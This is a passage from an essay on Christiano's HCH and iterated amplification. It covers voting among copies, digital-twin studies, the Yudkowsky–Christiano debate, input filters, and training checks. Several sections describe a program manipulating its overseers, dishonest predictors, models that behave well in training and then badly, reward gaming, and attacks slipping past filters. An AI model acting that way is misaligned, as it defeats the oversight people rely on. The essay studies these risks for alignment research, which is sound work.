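Copies start every call with the same aims, which was the main point in Wei Dai's reply to the comparison with companies. They also know how their colleagues think. Someone who delegates to a stranger has to guess how the stranger will interpret "reasonable" and whether he will mention doubts he considers minor. When Hugh delegates to a copy of himself, he can ask himself what he would do if he received the message. If he knows that he tends to skip arithmetic when he is tired, he can ask the copy to show its working.

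Copies can also rely on shared conventions without explaining them in their messages. Before anyone copies him, Hugh can decide that "about" means within 20 per cent and that he always lists his doubts last. This saves words when inputs are limited. A manual could teach a mixed group these conventions, but Hugh's copies also share habits that he has never noticed.

### Three answers to every subquestion

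If the human lapses once in a million days, as Christiano guesses, cousin_it's tree would contain about 1,100 lapses. The harm they do depends on how errors spread. In the worst case, any bad subanswer spoils the answer above it, so a single lapse anywhere ruins the final answer and the tree is almost certain to fail. Even at one lapse in a billion days, the rate Christiano hopes for, the tree would complete all its calls without a lapse only a third of the time.

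Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several usually trustworthy copies into a group that fails much less often than any one of them. According to the online essay *Borrowed Judgment*, John von Neumann proved in 1956 that redundancy can make a computation reliable even if its parts are error-prone. In a tree, the simplest version is to send each subquestion to three copies and keep the answer that at least two give.

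The following calculation is only an illustration. It takes Christiano's guess at face value, treats every answer as either good or bad, and assumes that lapses are independent. Let p be the chance of a lapse in one call and b the number of subquestions per copy. Number the levels from the bottom, and let f(d) be the chance that a copy on level d returns a bad answer. Copies on the lowest level ask nobody, so f(1) = p. Higher up, the majority of three is bad if at least two of the three answers are, which has a probability of about 3f(d − 1)². With b subquestions, this gives

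f(d) ≈ p + 3b · f(d − 1)².

If p is one in a million and b is 10, the second term is about 3 in 100 billion at the second level. It stays about that small at every higher level, so the answer at the top is bad about one time in a million. Nearly all of the remaining risk is that Hugh lapses at the top after receiving good replies.

The method tolerates a far less reliable person. Errors level off, however tall the tree, if the equation f = p + 3b · f² has a solution, which requires

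p ≤ 1/(12b).

With ten subquestions, the person can lapse in at most one call in 120. Someone who lapses on two days a year would be reliable enough, and the tree would give a bad answer about 0.7 per cent of the time. A person who lapses on one day in fifty would be too unreliable, because copies on the seventh level would already be almost certain to answer badly.

Each copy now sends out 30 messages instead of ten, so the tree grows to about 2 × 10¹³ calls, roughly 18,000 times as many as before. About 20 million of these calls contain a lapse, yet the final answer is almost always good. Running the original tree three times and voting at the end would take far fewer calls, but it wouldn't help, because each of the three trees would almost certainly fail, so the copies have to catch errors close to where they arise.

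Voting also takes up the copies' time. If a copy reads every reply himself, he has 16 minutes for each reply instead of 48 for each subquestion. Christiano raised the same concern, that copies who have to criticise one another's proposals have less time to think about their own.

### When good answers differ

Counting votes works only if good answers match. If three sensible copies are asked what could go wrong with the tunnel, one might say flooding, another subsidence and the third a bankrupt contractor, so no answer gets a majority. Christiano gives the extreme case of 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one at random. If copies can't recognise one another's good answers, no vote brings the failure rate below 1 per cent.

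He therefore proposed that the three copies first talk and each suggest an answer. Each copy then approves the suggestions he finds acceptable, and the one with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. For this to work when one copy has lapsed, the other two have to recognise a good suggestion more often than they would by chance.

In a tall tree, slightly more often isn't enough. Let r be the chance that a lapsed copy's suggestion wins against two good ones. For small error rates, the chance of a bad answer is then about

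f(d) ≈ p + 3br · f(d − 1).

If r is one third, three copies are no better than one. If r is one tenth, errors roughly triple from each level to the next, and a lapse rate of one in a million becomes a failure rate of about 3 per cent at the top. Errors stop growing only if r is below 1/(3b), or one in thirty for ten subquestions. So for questions without a single right answer, the copies have to be very good at spotting a bad suggestion. Christiano did not estimate how good they would be.

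Christiano assumed that the members of the group are about equally able, because a much cleverer saboteur could mislead the others in ways they wouldn't anticipate. Copies of one person have an advantage here because a copy that lapses is no cleverer than the rest, while the person who lapses in a mixed tree may be its cleverest member.

Longer tasks raise another difficulty, because if each of three copies has a different plan and the vote chooses one copy's first step, the other two may not know how to continue. Christiano wanted the group to develop a shared record of the plan, so that the others can carry on if the copy that devised it fails. This is presumably easier for people who would have had much the same plan anyway.

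### Errors that all copies share

One commenter objected to Christiano's proposal, arguing that nobody gains anything by combining three identical agents. This is true for perfect copies, because simulations that start from the same moment and receive the same message will all do the same thing, including any lapse. To make lapses independent, the designer has to introduce variation, perhaps by changing the wording of the question or copying Hugh on different days.

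Variation of this kind doesn't change what Hugh has believed for years. Suppose every copy gives the same wrong answer on a fraction s of questions. If s is one in a million, this happens on about 1,100 of the questions in cousin_it's tree, as many as there were lapses, and voting removes none of these errors. If any bad subanswer spoils the answer above it, s must be below one in 1.6 billion for an even chance of a good final answer, whereas with voting the same tree could tolerate a lapse in one call out of 120.

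That assumption is too pessimistic for most misconceptions. If Hugh has mistaken beliefs about antibiotics, they will spoil his answers to many medical questions but won't affect the choice between two transit designs. But if he is wrong about how cities pay for tunnels, the error will affect a whole branch of the transit question, and no copy of him in the tree will contradict it.

Using a mix of people helps if they are wrong about different things. If three people are each wrong on 1 per cent of questions, independently, their majority is wrong on only 0.03 per cent. If they all learned half of their errors from the same textbook, their majority is wrong on about 0.5 per cent, and adding more readers of that textbook wouldn't bring it below 0.5 per cent.

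A mixed vote can also waste an expert's knowledge. Suppose an engineer answers yes-or-no questions about tunnels correctly 95 per cent of the time, and two colleagues from other fields manage 60 per cent. The majority of the three is right only 82 per cent of the time, so the tree should send such questions to the engineer alone.

Agreement is also not always more convincing when it comes from different people. Claveau and Grenier show that the opposite claim, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, can fail however likely the sources are to be unreliable. In an invented example, one informant in ten always knows the answer, and the others guess afresh each time, saying "yes" on a fifth of occasions. Two informants are 2.4 times as likely to both say "yes" if "yes" is true as if it is false. One informant asked twice is 3.8 times as likely to say "yes" both times, because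 a person who is guessing would rarely repeat the less common answer. Agreement between two copies of Hugh is therefore some evidence that he isn't guessing, but not that what he learned is true.

### Specialists at some nodes

Specialists also offer a way around limits on what one person can learn. In a discussion published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's approach has a bottleneck. He described the tree as copies of a clever agent who hasn't learned much mathematics, each running for at most a day in total. A mixed tree could put a mathematician wherever a question requires mathematics, so no single person would have to study every field before being copied.

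Somebody still has to decide who receives each question, which also takes some expertise. A copy who doesn't recognise the house-number puzzle as a case of Pell's equation may not think to send it to a number theorist, and he can't check the reply. Hugh also has at least some reason to believe that a copy wants what he wants, while a specialist may skew an estimate to favour a project she hopes to see built.

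Adding people also gives attackers more weaknesses to exploit, but a message that manipulates the engineer may not affect the economist who reads her reply, so the attack may not spread as far up the tree.

A compromise is to use specialists for facts and Hugh for splitting questions, combining replies and judging what matters. But facts are hard to separate from judgments. An engineer who calls a tunnel "safe" has already decided how much risk is acceptable, so Hugh would have to ask her for the probability of an accident and make that decision himself.

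### One person's values or many

If value judgments also go to different people, the answer can depend on who receives which question. Suppose design A costs 100 million less to build, while design B saves 200 million in repairs twenty years from now. Someone who discounts the future at 2 per cent a year values the later saving at 135 million today and prefers B. Someone who discounts it at 5 per cent values it at 75 million and prefers A. Neither has made a mistake, so adding voters only shows which view is more common among them and doesn't bring the group closer to a correct answer.

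Voting on each subquestion can produce an answer that most of the voters reject. Suppose a city should build a tunnel only if it is both safe and affordable.

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economist | Yes | No | No |
| Planner | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A tree that votes separately on safety and affordability concludes that the city should build, even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. Theorists of group decisions call this the discursive dilemma. Except for lapses, copies of one person avoid it because they start with the same view on each point.

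The purpose of HCH was to specify one person's enlightened judgment, and a mixed tree may return a judgment that nobody holds. But it isn't obvious why Hugh's discount rate should settle what a city builds. The designer could instead give each of several people a separate tree and let them vote on the final answers. That keeps each set of values consistent, and three trees need only three times as many calls as one. However, every call in a tree would share its owner's blind spots, unless all the trees can consult the same specialists on facts.

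### Attempts to copy real people

All this assumes that somebody can copy Hugh. The closest attempts so far are digital twins, which are language models given a lot of information about one person and set up to answer as that person would. The best-known study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), reported a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Relative accuracy is a twin's accuracy divided by how often people repeat their own answers two weeks later.

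*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the revised version of the study. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted survey answers it hadn't seen. The table shows how often each method matched a participant's answer.

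| Method | Matching answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35 |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3 |
| Demographics only | 60.4 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8 |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 |

Relative accuracy makes such results look better than they are, because giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75 per cent of people's own consistency without distinguishing between individuals. Still, the interview and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between predictions from demographics and the person's own second attempt.

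The interviews and surveys didn't help the twins predict behaviour in five economic games, played for real money, that tested traits such as generosity and trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people who repeated the games differed from their first choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when incentives change. This failure is more serious for Hugh's tree than a few missed survey answers, because the tree has to apply his values to new cases.

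Twins in general do worse on unfamiliar questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes twins of more than 2,000 Americans, each based on over 500 answers. The twins' answers matched the person's 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 81.7 per cent for people repeating their own answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close a twin's answer came to the person's, relative to the length of the scale. Full twins scored 0.748, twins with only demographic information 0.746, the model with no information about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629.

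The full information did help the twins rank people. Across participants, the average correlation between twin and person was 0.20 with full information and 0.15 with demographics, both weak. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve while accuracy doesn't. If two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, demographic twins might predict 3 for both, and twins with full information might predict 3 and 5. The twins with full information get the order right, but each prediction is still one point off, as it was for the demographic twins.

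The two groups of researchers disagree on whether a twin resembles its person or just the underlying model. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to those of the model without personal information than to those of the humans. In Park and colleagues' test, with 200 participants, the full twins matched their person 73 per cent of the time and a generic simulation 64 per cent. Park and colleagues' newer model may explain part of the difference, but Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none gave a higher correlation than their best setting with GPT-4.1. The questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues found that the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues deliberately used new material, which is closer to what a copy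 in HCH would face.

Later work also warns against judging twins by averages. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling predictions among participants leaves the average unchanged. In their tests, twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality questionnaires. Models often scored close to people in general, and GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

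More training may not fix this. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a finding that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, systematically makes models behave less like humans. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly where their humans made mistakes. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their humans were, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. A tree of such twins would know more than Hugh and lack some of his blind spots, but it would also apply values that aren't his.

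Mixing twins of different people would restore less variety than mixing the people themselves. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. If the same language model plays the engineer, the economist and the planner, all three may make the same mistakes, and a vote among them can't correct mistakes they share.

Hugh isn't perfectly consistent either. If every survey question had two possible answers and people gave their usual one with a fixed probability, the 79.5 per cent agreement after two weeks would mean they give the other one about 12 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of three answers would reduce that to about 4 per cent. Most of these changes are not lapses, since a person can change their mind or hesitate between two reasonable views. But if Hugh's view of a saving in twenty years varies this much, "Hugh's answer"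 depends partly on the day somebody copies him.

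## Whether one setting of all the choices can work

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the answers to the choices about the human don't work together, though each seems sensible on its own. For example, if a day is too short to learn calculus, the copies can have longer, and if long messages are dangerous, they can read less. When he raised a difficulty with Christiano, the reply often dealt with it but seemed to make another worse. He saw no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works". He printed Christiano's replies alongside his objections and warned that he might be attacking his own misunderstanding of the proposal.

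### What good copies add up to

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large group of small agents would look like in practice. Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with no idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky thought a person's good intentions affect only what that person understands. If kind people each operate one part of a computer, the program it runs can still do harm. Letting them depart from the rules now and then doesn't help, because none of them can tell what the program is for.

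Christiano answered that he had never relied on aligned parts making an aligned whole. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because some process in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them into more capable ones without introducing such a process, and repeat. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives an example of how this can fail. An operator wants YouTube to earn more, and one group of assistants suggests increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know why anyone wants more views, counts every view three times.

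Yudkowsky also proposed a test of competence in which the copies know arithmetic, can learn algebra within their one day, and have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives (how fast a slope changes). He knew of no intuitive picture that would let someone without calculus use the whole method in a design, though people can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration. He suspected that the copies could invent the method only by running a program they didn't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. If that program were cleverer than the copies and sought their approval, he expected it to manipulate them.

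Christiano suggested running an experiment. He thought amplification could do things that seemed harder than inventing this method. But developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so the two men would have to find simpler tasks on which they expected different results. Ought ran similar experiments with a relay of programmers and with film reviews, though neither required anyone to invent a concept.

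Yudkowsky gave another example, about where improvement comes from. Christiano had modeled amplification on AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which alternates between searching and imitating the search. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo has an outside standard, since somebody wins each game. He imagined a different Go network whose moves improve with longer runs, but only up to a point. Training a copy to jump straight to the result of a long run wouldn't get past that point, because nothing would show whether the later moves were any better. The human in HCH is in the same position as this network. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long, but he believed that humans, even with little time each, eventually reach good enough answers.

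### Copying people well enough

Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things. But as he understood the plan, each simulated person would work for only a day, because people who needed a month per answer couldn't supply enough training examples. The first agents would also be less able than an average human. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each live for a day would ever invent fire or the wheel, however many of them there were.

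More able people are harder to imitate, though. Exact imitation attracted Yudkowsky because an exact copy of Hugh has only the properties Hugh has. This avoids what he called the X-and-only-X problem. It's easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. However, imitating someone perfectly takes more ability than outdoing them. It's harder to build a Go program whose play scholars can't distinguish from the master Shusaku's than one that beats him. A system able to copy Hugh exactly would therefore be extremely powerful, and someone would have to make it safe before HCH could help.

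A less powerful system can produce a rougher copy, but whether the copy can be trusted depends on what it gets wrong. Yudkowsky would still largely trust a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, but not one that merely passed for human in conversation, since it could have any harmful property that a human can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and said he didn't depend on it. He hoped that a more capable overseer, assembled from earlier models, could inspect how a new model had arrived at an action. He also hoped to find the situations in which a model would behave badly before they arose. The copies could then make many mistakes without becoming dangerous. He wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either check was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

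In a later exchange, someone summarised Yudkowsky as saying that faithful copies of a person will come years too late, and that imperfect ones will kill you if they do vast amounts of work. The researcher whose plan they were discussing agreed about plain imitation. He thought that a model which only looks like the person, with no other guarantee, is unsafe to amplify and probably unsafe even to train. Defenders of imitation reply that being indistinguishable from a human is a safe thing to optimise for, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe should justify every step that leads to it.

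The time budget also affects the cost of checking the copies. Christiano had once described training a million different predictors of human behaviour and exposing the dishonest ones by comparing their predictions with what real people do. Yudkowsky supposed that a tree sends a quadrillion messages, and that a false message in any of a billion places could corrupt its answer. A dishonest predictor then needs to reserve only a millionth of its probability for false messages. After n tests against real people, its odds relative to an honest predictor have fallen only to about

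(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

Seven million tests bring this down to roughly one in 1,100. Because some of the million predictors could gain an advantage through lucky bets, Yudkowsky estimated that 14 million tests would be needed. These would take 56,000 working years with one-day calls and 1,750 with 15-minute calls.

A million people could do the one-day tests in 14 days each, but all of them would have to be suitable. Yudkowsky thought finding even a hundred people trustworthy enough was a huge demand, whereas Christiano said needing a million wouldn't be a dealbreaker. Christiano also guessed that a better method would need only a fixed number of tests per bad predictor, whatever the size of the tree, though by then he had become pessimistic about using so many predictors.

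Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could get a powerful aligned AI system this way without already having an aligned superintelligence. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with the account of them, but thought most of them also affect other approaches to alignment. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he said he could use.

### How the choices constrain one another

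A short time limit can't replace an input limit, because a person can read 38 words, the length allowed by the 10³⁰ inputs that Christiano considers unsafe, in about nine seconds. Short calls also make a manual more necessary, because they depend on good decomposition and Bob has little time to work that out himself. A manual makes it easier to find a suitable Bob, but its authors need the foresight that he can do without. Saunders showed how demanding this becomes when overseers can read only a few words. A capable person who reads a summary of the relevant facts may decide well without any theory of how to decide. With so little to read, overseers need the manual to supply that theory, or at least a procedure for finding it, with criteria for a good theory, a set of candidates, and some idea of how likely each is to be right. The manual's authors have to do all this before any tree runs,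 unless they trust a less restricted tree to help them.

One commenter thought Saunders overstated the contrast with unrestricted reading, because splitting a task into 15-minute pieces requires a lot of explicit reasoning even if people may read whatever they like.

With a limit of a few words, the person and the time budget matter only while somebody fills in the lookup table. A wise researcher could in principle spend a day on each response, but a hundred million entries would then take 400,000 working years, compared with 12,500 at 15 minutes each, so there would again be pressure to work quickly. A person under a tight limit is equivalent to a table. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts a table could do some task, however many times the tree uses it, should also doubt that a person under that limit could.

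An input limit may also conflict with the obvious safety rule against running arbitrary programs. In one forum discussion, a participant argued that HCH is just a group of humans, so a designer can tell them not to do anything that foolish. Someone replied that under a tight limit, it isn't clear how else the copies could do complex tasks. A manual that forbids running such programs may therefore leave the copies unable to do the work, but permitting it recreates Yudkowsky's scenario of kind people operating a computer they don't understand.

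### Three complete designs

Because these choices interact, fewer combinations make sense than the number of choices suggests. The table compares three designs whose settings at least suit one another.

| Design | Competence | Why it might be safe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wise researcher with days per call, free judgment and unrestricted reading | High for each call, since she can study, reflect and see the whole problem | She means well, knows the dangers and can notice when a plan looks wrong | One attack works on every copy, and each training example takes days |
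| A trained worker with 15 minutes and a manual, who reads what he has time for | Good if the question splits into parts that take minutes to understand | The manual forbids known mistakes, and its authors can test how workers apply it | He reads enough to meet an attack but too little to judge the whole plan |
| A tested table of responses to inputs of about ten words | Unknown, and poor at tasks that depend on seeing a whole text | The authors can examine every response before the tree runs | Nobody knows how to write it, and harmless responses can add up to a harmful computation |

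At 400 words a page, the researcher can read the builder's entire hundred-page proposal for the transit system in under three hours and still have days to think. The worker could read about nine pages if he did nothing else. In the third design, no node sees more than a phrase of the proposal, and pointers stand in for the rest. The worker's advantage is in training, because each of his examples takes minutes instead of days.

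The worker may be a worse compromise than he looks, because nine pages can easily contain an attack and 15 minutes gives him little time for judgment. He seems best suited to routine questions that come from trusted people and that somebody already knows how to split. The researcher is a better choice for a few important questions, because she might notice that the question itself is wrong. Only the table has a safety argument that doesn't weaken as the number of messages grows, but that argument covers individual responses, not the programs they might form together.

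### Keeping up with less careful competitors

According to the FAQ, Christiano wants assistants that are safe and can also compete with unaligned ones, because otherwise people would have a reason to use the unaligned ones. In the FAQ's example, two countries are racing to build powerful AI. Both know the danger, but neither is willing to limit the power of its systems. If their assistants remain under control, the assistants can help them negotiate a treaty, but the countries wouldn't be using these assistants if they were much weaker than unaligned ones.

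Hubinger distinguishes training competitiveness, which concerns the resources needed to produce a system, from performance competitiveness, which concerns how well the finished system works. The researcher's slow examples are a problem for training, while a table that can translate French only by looking up words is a problem for performance. Yudkowsky put the acceptable slowdown closer to a factor of 20 than a million, while Christiano thought even a factor of ten would be almost totally doomed. HCH's free labour doesn't help meet these requirements, because computation in real systems costs money.

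In a discussion with Wei Dai about reward engineering, the design of training signals, Hubinger wrote that a low-bandwidth overseer "seems unlikely to be competitive", though it would be nice if it worked. Wei Dai asked whether Christiano agreed, because Christiano had been evenly split between the two kinds of overseer when he last talked about them. Hubinger thought a better way to handle "weird hacky inputs" was something like filtered HCH, which screens messages before a copy reads them instead of making every message too short to be dangerous. Copies could then read a whole sentence or contract and keep the skills that depend on it.

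The filter would have to miss very few attacks. Suppose each of the 1.1 billion calls in cousin_it's tree begins with one message, and one message in a million contains an attack. The filter would then face about 1,100 attacks, and to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, it could miss only about one attack in 10,500. If it also blocks 1 per cent of harmless messages, 11 million calls never receive their question. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that misses are independent, but an attacker who finds one message that gets through can send it again.

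A filter may also be designed to catch the wrong kind of message. In another forum discussion, someone suggested thinking of HCH's failures as attractors, patterns that a system tends to return to after a disturbance. A string of flashing lights that brainwashes people into passing it on would be a poor attractor, because if it arrived slightly garbled, the person would respond more normally, and the next message would be more normal still. The patterns that last would look like ordinary human nature "turned up to 11". A tree might slide into flattery or zeal, for example, without any message looking strange enough for a filter to stop. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch at MIT, describes a cryptographic impossibility result for aligning language models with input filters, which is another reason not to rely on a filter alone.

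### When the human drops out

Hubinger also expected the human to drop out of the process fairly quickly. Once the model X has learned to split questions properly, Hubinger would let it take over the role of the person H in iterated amplification. Write Amplifyˣ(X) for X consulting copies of X. Training then aims for

X(q) = Amplifyˣ(X)(q) for every question q.

Hugh no longer appears in this equation. His time budget, manual and reading limits can affect the result only through what X learned from him earlier. This makes long calls more practical, because a few thousand careful examples might be enough. But X now has the same problem as Yudkowsky's Go network. If X has learned a slightly wrong idea of how Hugh values a saving in twenty years, it can satisfy the equation perfectly and keep the mistake, since no new answer from Hugh will contradict it.

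Hubinger therefore wanted a separate check on the model. During training, an amplified model inspects the next few models to verify that their workings are transparent and that they are doing the right thing. If the inspection fails, a binary search finds the last model for which it still works, which takes only about ten inspections for a thousand models. His post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the failure that concerned him, in which a model performs well in training but later behaves terribly on some input.

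The method assumes that models change slowly and continuously. Wei Dai wasn't sure they would, because people sometimes see where a series of improvements is leading and jump straight there, and a training algorithm might do the same. The earliest models have no trusted predecessor to inspect them. For these, Hubinger relied on a human with good tools for looking inside a model, so the human's ability would matter most at the start.

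Imitation may not be the main way that X learns. Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification) explains that Christiano and his colleagues usually had in mind reinforcement learning, in which X learns to produce answers that the amplified human rates highly. The FAQ describes imitation mainly as a way to get a new model started. Most of the assurance of alignment comes from rewards, combined with rare but thorough audits and severe penalties for any sign of subversion.

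Christiano thought imitation could fail once the amplified human became too capable for X to copy, because the closest copy X could manage might give bad results unless the designer had a very good definition of "close". Reinforcement learning avoids that problem, but Wei Dai worried that X could exploit any flaw in how the human evaluates answers. Reinforcement learning also changes the qualities the human needs, since Hugh has to avoid being fooled by X's answers instead of writing good ones himself.

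In the same list, Dai wrote that he expected such a system to serve some combination of the user, the developer, and even law enforcement or other government agencies, so he found it very misleading to call it corrigible to the user. If he is right, even a perfect choice of Hugh would determine only part of what the system does.

On AXRP in June 2025, David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), a more recent method that keeps the human as judge and tries to stop a model from gaming its reward over several steps. Training scores each action by whether a human thinks it is generally a good thing to do. The model therefore gains nothing from an early action that sets up a later trick unless the human approves of that action. The human has to look ahead, as a free-judging copy does at a node. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether this could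 lead to AI that is smarter than humans. If a person can't see why an unusual plan is good, the model has no incentive to learn it, which is the loss of ability that Christiano expected from a guarded human.

### A stopgap with unrestricted reading

Saunders believed that Christiano's case for safety depended on input limits, but he still saw uses for the high-bandwidth overseer. Some version of it could be built with the technology of the time, without anyone first solving the philosophy of decision-making. Somebody might also find another defence against attacks. Christiano thought it might be possible to make the final trained model secure even if the humans who taught it weren't.

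It also makes sense to test unrestricted reading first. If people can't solve a problem when they can read everything, they won't solve it reading ten words at a time. If they can solve it, researchers can try to split each step further until the pieces fit within an input limit.

Saunders's most practical suggestion was to use this version as a stopgap if nothing better is ready in time. It would do limited tasks for a limited period while researchers looked for an approach that can grow safely. A rough calculation shows why both limits matter. Suppose again that one call in a billion produces an attack. A tree with eight levels instead of cousin_it's ten makes about 11 million calls, so it has a 1 per cent chance of containing an attack. After a hundred questions to trees of this size, the chance that at least one contained an attack is 67 per cent, the same as for a single question to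 the full tree. Saunders wanted techniques for finding out how far such a system could grow before it failed, without which the people running the stopgap would have to guess when to stop.
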